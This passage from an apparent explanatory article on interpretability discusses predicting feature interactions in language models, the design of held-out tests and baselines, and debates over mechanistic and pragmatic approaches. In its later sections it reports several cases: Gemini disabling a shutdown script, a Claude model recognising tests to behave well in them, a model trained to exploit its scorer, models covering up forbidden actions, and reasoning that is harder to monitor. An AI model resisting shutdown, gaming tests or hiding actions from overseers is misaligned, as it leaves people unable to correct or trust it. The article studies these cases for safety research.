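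Nadaf used a related measurement to test a prediction about emergent misalignment. One theory implied that the persona directions would be unusually flat, meaning that a model could move along them with almost no increase in loss. Contrary to this prediction, Nadaf found no flat direction, and the total curvature was about seven times that of random directions.

A susceptibility measures how much a part of a model, such as an attention head, would respond to a slight change in the mix of training data, such as a little more computer code. *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced the method on a language model with 3 million parameters. Attention heads responded differently to different kinds of data, and grouping them by their responses separated sets of heads whose functions researchers already knew. This checked the method against known answers but did not test whether it can forecast behaviour.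 The method's main weakness is that calculating the responses requires sampling many nearby parameter settings, which researchers can do only approximately.

*Patterning* (2026) uses susceptibilities in the other direction, to choose training data that will change a model's internal structure in a desired way. This does involve prediction, because the researchers choose the data before they see its effect. However, a susceptibility describes the response to a very small change, so the method assumes that the effects of several changes add up. Larger changes to the data could interact, as the four subjects did in Nadaf's experiment.

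*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) describes the aim of using such measurements throughout training to show when and where a mechanism forms. One obstacle is that researchers have no independent list of the mechanisms in a large pretrained model to check the measurements against.

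## Checking a prediction and deciding whether to rely on it

A prediction about combined features can look accurate because researchers chose its settings after seeing the results, as happened with some of the training forecasts. It can also succeed because the test combinations were less new than they seemed. Even when a prediction is accurate, a much simpler method might have done just as well.

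### Fixing the prediction in advance

Before testing a new combination, a researcher should write down the prompts, the features, the layer, the strength of each change and the measure of behaviour, along with the predicted value and how large an error would count as a failure. Any choice left open gives the researcher another chance to find a result that matches the prediction. Suppose a useless method has a 5% chance of appearing to work at any one setting. If the researcher tries 20 settings and the results are independent, there is a 64% chance that the method appears to work in at least one.

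*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares the field's problem to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotional content, because the researchers had made many comparisons without correcting for how many they made. Similarly, testing 780 pairs of features for interactions with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 39 apparent interactions even if none existed.

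According to Méloux and colleagues, SAEs and even causal experiments can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A researcher can check for this by running the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the network. If the feature labels look as convincing there, the trained model's labels are not good evidence of what it learned.

### Holding out whole combinations

New prompts may contain combinations that were already in the data used to fit the predictor, so a test on them may not show how well it predicts new combinations. Suppose a researcher has 40 concepts, such as languages, topics and formats, which make 780 pairs, and writes ten prompts for each pair. If the researcher sets aside two prompts from every pair for testing, the other eight are still used to fit the predictor. A predictor with a separate term for each pair could then score well by fitting each term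 to those eight prompts, which wouldn't help it predict the effect of a new pair.

To hold out a pair, the researcher has to set aside all ten of its prompts. A harder test holds out every pair that contains certain concepts, so that the predictor knows those concepts only from tests of each one alone. With five of the 40 concepts held out this way, the pairs divide as follows:

| Pairs | Number | Use |
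|---|---|---|
| Neither concept held out | 595 | Fitting, with some whole pairs set aside for testing |
| One concept held out | 175 | Testing whether predictions extend to a concept never seen in a pair |
| Both concepts held out | 10 | The hardest test, but with few pairs |

A concept's role can matter as well. In the two-hop experiment by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, the model failed when the second fact had never appeared as a second step in training. A test set without such facts would not have revealed the failure.

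A pair held out from the predictor may still have appeared many times in the language model's training data. The model might therefore have memorised the answer to a common combination, while the prediction relies on the assumption that the model builds the answer from parts.

### Three baselines

The additive model is the natural baseline for predictions of how large an effect will be. It did so well when Ma and colleagues removed active features that a new method could explain 90% of the variation in the same settings and still do worse. Reporting how much of the additive model's error the new method removes is therefore more informative than reporting the variation it explains. For example, a method that lowers the average squared error from 0.08 to 0.06 removes a quarter of the error.

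The baseline for a list of likely failures is a random ranking. Comparing against this baseline matters most when failures are common. For example, the interference ranking scored 0.873 on two-hop questions, only 0.089 better than chance.

The third baseline is a predictor that sees only the text, such as a language model that reads the prompt and guesses what the model being studied will do. If it predicts equally well, the features have added nothing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their work on translating activations into words. They checked the translations on five tasks, but expect that a language model given the original input would do well on all of them.

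Researchers have changed their minds after comparing their methods with baselines. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team predicted that classifiers built on a few SAE features would handle unfamiliar data better than the baselines, but found that they mostly did not.

### When a simplified account fails on new data

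Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, showed that an account of a model can fit familiar data almost perfectly but fail on new data. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent bracket still open. The first layer computes each bracket's depth, and the second uses the depth to find that open bracket.

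The researchers then simplified the second layer's queries and keys by keeping only the directions along which they varied most across 1,000 training strings. With just four directions, the simplified model gave nearly the same answers as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have predicted errors that the original did not make.

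Another simplification made the second layer attend only to the highest-scoring bracket instead of spreading its attention, and it erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original on new patterns, but on strings with deeper nesting it was slightly more accurate than the original, which got about 75% right. Anyone using it to predict the original would have missed some of the original's failures.

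A direction that varies little can still matter. Suppose an activation has a variance of 99 along one direction and 1 along another. An account that keeps only the first direction explains 99% of the variation. If the model uses the second direction only for an unusual combination of features, the account will look nearly complete until someone tests that combination. In the bracket models, the simplified version seemed to keep coarse information, such as whether the depth was odd or even, and lose finer distinctions.

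Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in four-layer models that they trained on Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The largest gaps were for names that had appeared earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement with the original model on these names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. But deeper nesting in Java produced no noticeable gap. The models were small, and the researchers simplified only one part at a time. They suspect that simplifying a whole circuit could have a larger effect.

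Later results are mixed. Ameisen and colleagues extracted features that failed on scrambled spelling, but the mechanism checks that Huang, Tao and colleagues used often worked on changed prompts. Those checks examine the new prompt itself instead of assuming the mechanism will still work.

### Spending 100 tests on 780 pairs

Return to the 780 pairs, and suppose the researcher can afford to test only 100 of them, using the same number of prompts for each. A pair fails if its behaviour differs from the additive prediction by more than an amount fixed in advance. The researcher ranks all the pairs by risk, tests the top 70, and tests another 30 chosen at random from the remaining 710. Imagine these results:

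| Group | Pairs tested | Failures found | Estimated failures in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked riskiest | 70 of 70 | 21 | 21 |
| All other pairs | 30 of 710 | 3 | 71 (95% range: 15 to 188) |

The top 70 pairs supply most of the failures to investigate. But they alone can't show whether the ranking works, since finding 21 failures among them would be no better than chance if 30% of all pairs failed.

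Only 10% of the randomly tested pairs failed, compared with 21 of the 70 pairs ranked highest. If the ranking were useless, a difference this large in its favour would occur only about one time in 40. The random tests also suggest that there were about 92 failures in total, so the top 70 contained only about 23% of them. The true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 58%, because the estimate depends on just three failures in the random tests.

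Even if none of the 30 random pairs had failed, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the failure rate at nearly 10%, or about 66 of the 710 pairs. A single dangerous pair outside the top 70 has only a 4% chance of being in the random sample. Choosing all 100 pairs at random would give a better estimate of the overall failure rate, but would find only about 12 failures instead of 24.

How good the prediction has to be depends on how the researcher will use it. These results would justify using the ranking to choose the next tests, but not skipping the other 680 pairs, which probably include about 68 failures. They also provide no evidence about the 9,880 possible triples.

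To find out whether the features helped, the researcher could divide the 70 places equally between the feature-based ranking and a text-only ranking, then compare how many failures turn up in each half. If the researcher uses any of the results to improve the predictor, those pairs no longer count as held out, and the next check needs new pairs.

### The case against explaining models from their parts

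Some critics think that predicting a model's behaviour from its parts is the wrong goal. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that researchers should start with larger patterns, because models have countless weak, nonlinear connections. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracing every molecule. By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2025), has described working out how models operate as overridingly important.

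Their strongest argument is about compression. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and a person can hold only a tiny fraction of that in mind. Much of the model's complexity handles cases that no simple rule covers, so an explanation short enough to understand will leave many of them out. Dangerous behavior often occurs in these cases. Rare combinations of features are an example, because an explanation can omit them and still be accurate on almost every ordinary prompt.

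Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to a poor track record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter most to a model, barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but responded most strongly to other kinds in a different dataset. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model involved in one task, but those parts explained less of the model's behavior when the task's format changed slightly.

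The compression argument is convincing against a short explanation of everything a model does, but weaker against an explanation of one interaction, which can leave out most of the model. For instance, Gao and colleagues used one small circuit to predict two of a model's unusual failures in closing lists of brackets, although they had trained the model to be readable.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to broad traits such as honesty, and uses them to control the model. This avoids having to explain every neuron, but anyone who changes several traits at once still has to know how the effects combine. The steering experiment by Ma and colleagues showed that simply adding the separate effects can predict the combined effect poorly.

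### Google DeepMind's pragmatic approach

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave up near-complete reverse-engineering as their goal, though they don't think everyone should. They now start with a safety problem, choose a measurable task that stands in for it (a proxy task), and then try the simplest methods first.

The main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in existing tests, but it had become better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAE features did no better than this simple vector.

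In another case, the DeepMind team tested an explanation of a model's behaviour without needing its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

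Nanda reports in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that SAEs were good at suggesting explanations researchers had not thought of, but simpler tools were better at detecting or changing a concept researchers could already name. A researcher might therefore use an SAE to find which features are active in a strange failure, then build a steering vector for each concept and measure the interaction directly.

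Under the pragmatic approach, Nanda and colleagues still accept a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task if it concerns behaviour that matters for safety. They also warn against trusting a proxy too much. A lie detector that detects only open admissions such as "I should lie now" could score very well on a benchmark but miss real deception.

### Replies from researchers who still want mechanisms

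One commenter on the DeepMind post objected that the most important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for using them, citing Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. Nanda and colleagues concede that this might be true of interpretability, and they want part of the field to continue with basic science. But they expect too many researchers to choose it because they enjoy it.

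Nick Cammarata of Goodfire replied more directly in October 2026, arguing that neurons in large modern models are much easier to understand than researchers had believed. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the argument at length in *I Can See Everything*. Cammarata audited Qwen3-32B by neuron "poles", which appear to be the positive and negative sides of each neuron. About 90% had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

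Cammarata thinks researchers mistook neurons that respond to one broad concept for neurons that respond to several unrelated ones. An image model had a well-known neuron that responded to both cats and cars, which seemed to be a clear case of superposition. It turned out to respond to V shapes. Other neurons come to detect related things. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

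If this holds up, researchers could use neurons as their units instead of SAE features. Neurons are part of the model, so there would be no reconstruction error, and the connections between them are already in the weights. But the audit tested only whether each neuron has a recognisable function, so it doesn't show that anyone can predict what two neurons will do together. Thresholds, attention and normalisation would still make their effects interact. Mowshowitz considers the work important but thinks some of the claims made for it are overstated.

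Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a commentary on Cammarata's claim, describes a scenario in which developers switch off the parts of a model that cheat or deceive and strengthen the good ones. That would be safe only if developers could also predict how the changes interact.

### Turning a whole activation into text

Another option is to describe the whole activation at once instead of combining the labels of its features. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turn an activation into words and back without needing a question. Training rewards them for rebuilding the original activation accurately, and the rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation.

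A text description of the combined features can include something missing from the separate features. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on a model that others had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers. SAE features revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive behind them. The text descriptions sometimes included the motive. AI auditors that used the descriptions found it 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Without the descriptions, they found it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

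Researchers can also use a description to predict the effect of changing an activation. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet about someone grabbing a carrot, a description of its activation suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit theme in the description with a mouse theme, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. This worked about half the time. Researchers could measure how two ideas interact by editing them separately and then together.

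The descriptions need checking because they often contain invented details. General themes and claims that recur over several tokens are more accurate. Researchers can check a claim about the prompt by reading the prompt, but a false claim about how the model connects two ideas is much harder to catch. The method also takes a lot of compute, since it generates hundreds of tokens for each activation.

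More importantly, the tool needs an activation to describe, so it can help explain a combination that someone has already run but can't rank the hundreds that nobody has run. Researchers could write a description of a new combination and turn it into an activation, but a real prompt might produce a different activation.

The Jacobian lens is a simpler tool that uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts a model represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that more reliably shows the intermediate results in a model's reasoning. On a two-hop question, this version might show whether the model has found the bridge entity, but not whether the model will use that entity correctly.

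### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components and describing how they interact. In a December 2026 update, Lindsey writes that the team now prioritises work that is likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving practical. Anthropic already uses such translation tools in its monitoring, though they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

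The change is partly because newer models reveal less in their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading the reasoning was enough to explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown, but it may not be enough to explain what these newer models do.

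Another reason is that Anthropic has more real incidents to investigate, including attempts by models to cover up forbidden actions. An investigator knows which prompt caused the problem and can examine the activations it produced. Predicting an incident is harder because the relevant combination may be one nobody has considered. Anthropic's decision therefore reflects what is most useful soon, and it doesn't show that interactions between components are impossible to predict.

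Developers can also test behaviour without looking inside the model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes fixed tests for known failures, monitoring of real use, and AI agents that search for new kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI can't test every situation either, and one of its central research questions is how well the results apply to unfamiliar ones. In one study, models that often reasoned about what a test was designed to detect respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests, which is the opposite of what one might expect. Models with better test results still tended to behave better in real use.

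In the 780-pair plan, agents that search for misbehaviour could take over some of the 70 tests of risky pairs, but not the 30 random tests, because failures in the pairs the agents chose would not show how common failures are in the rest.
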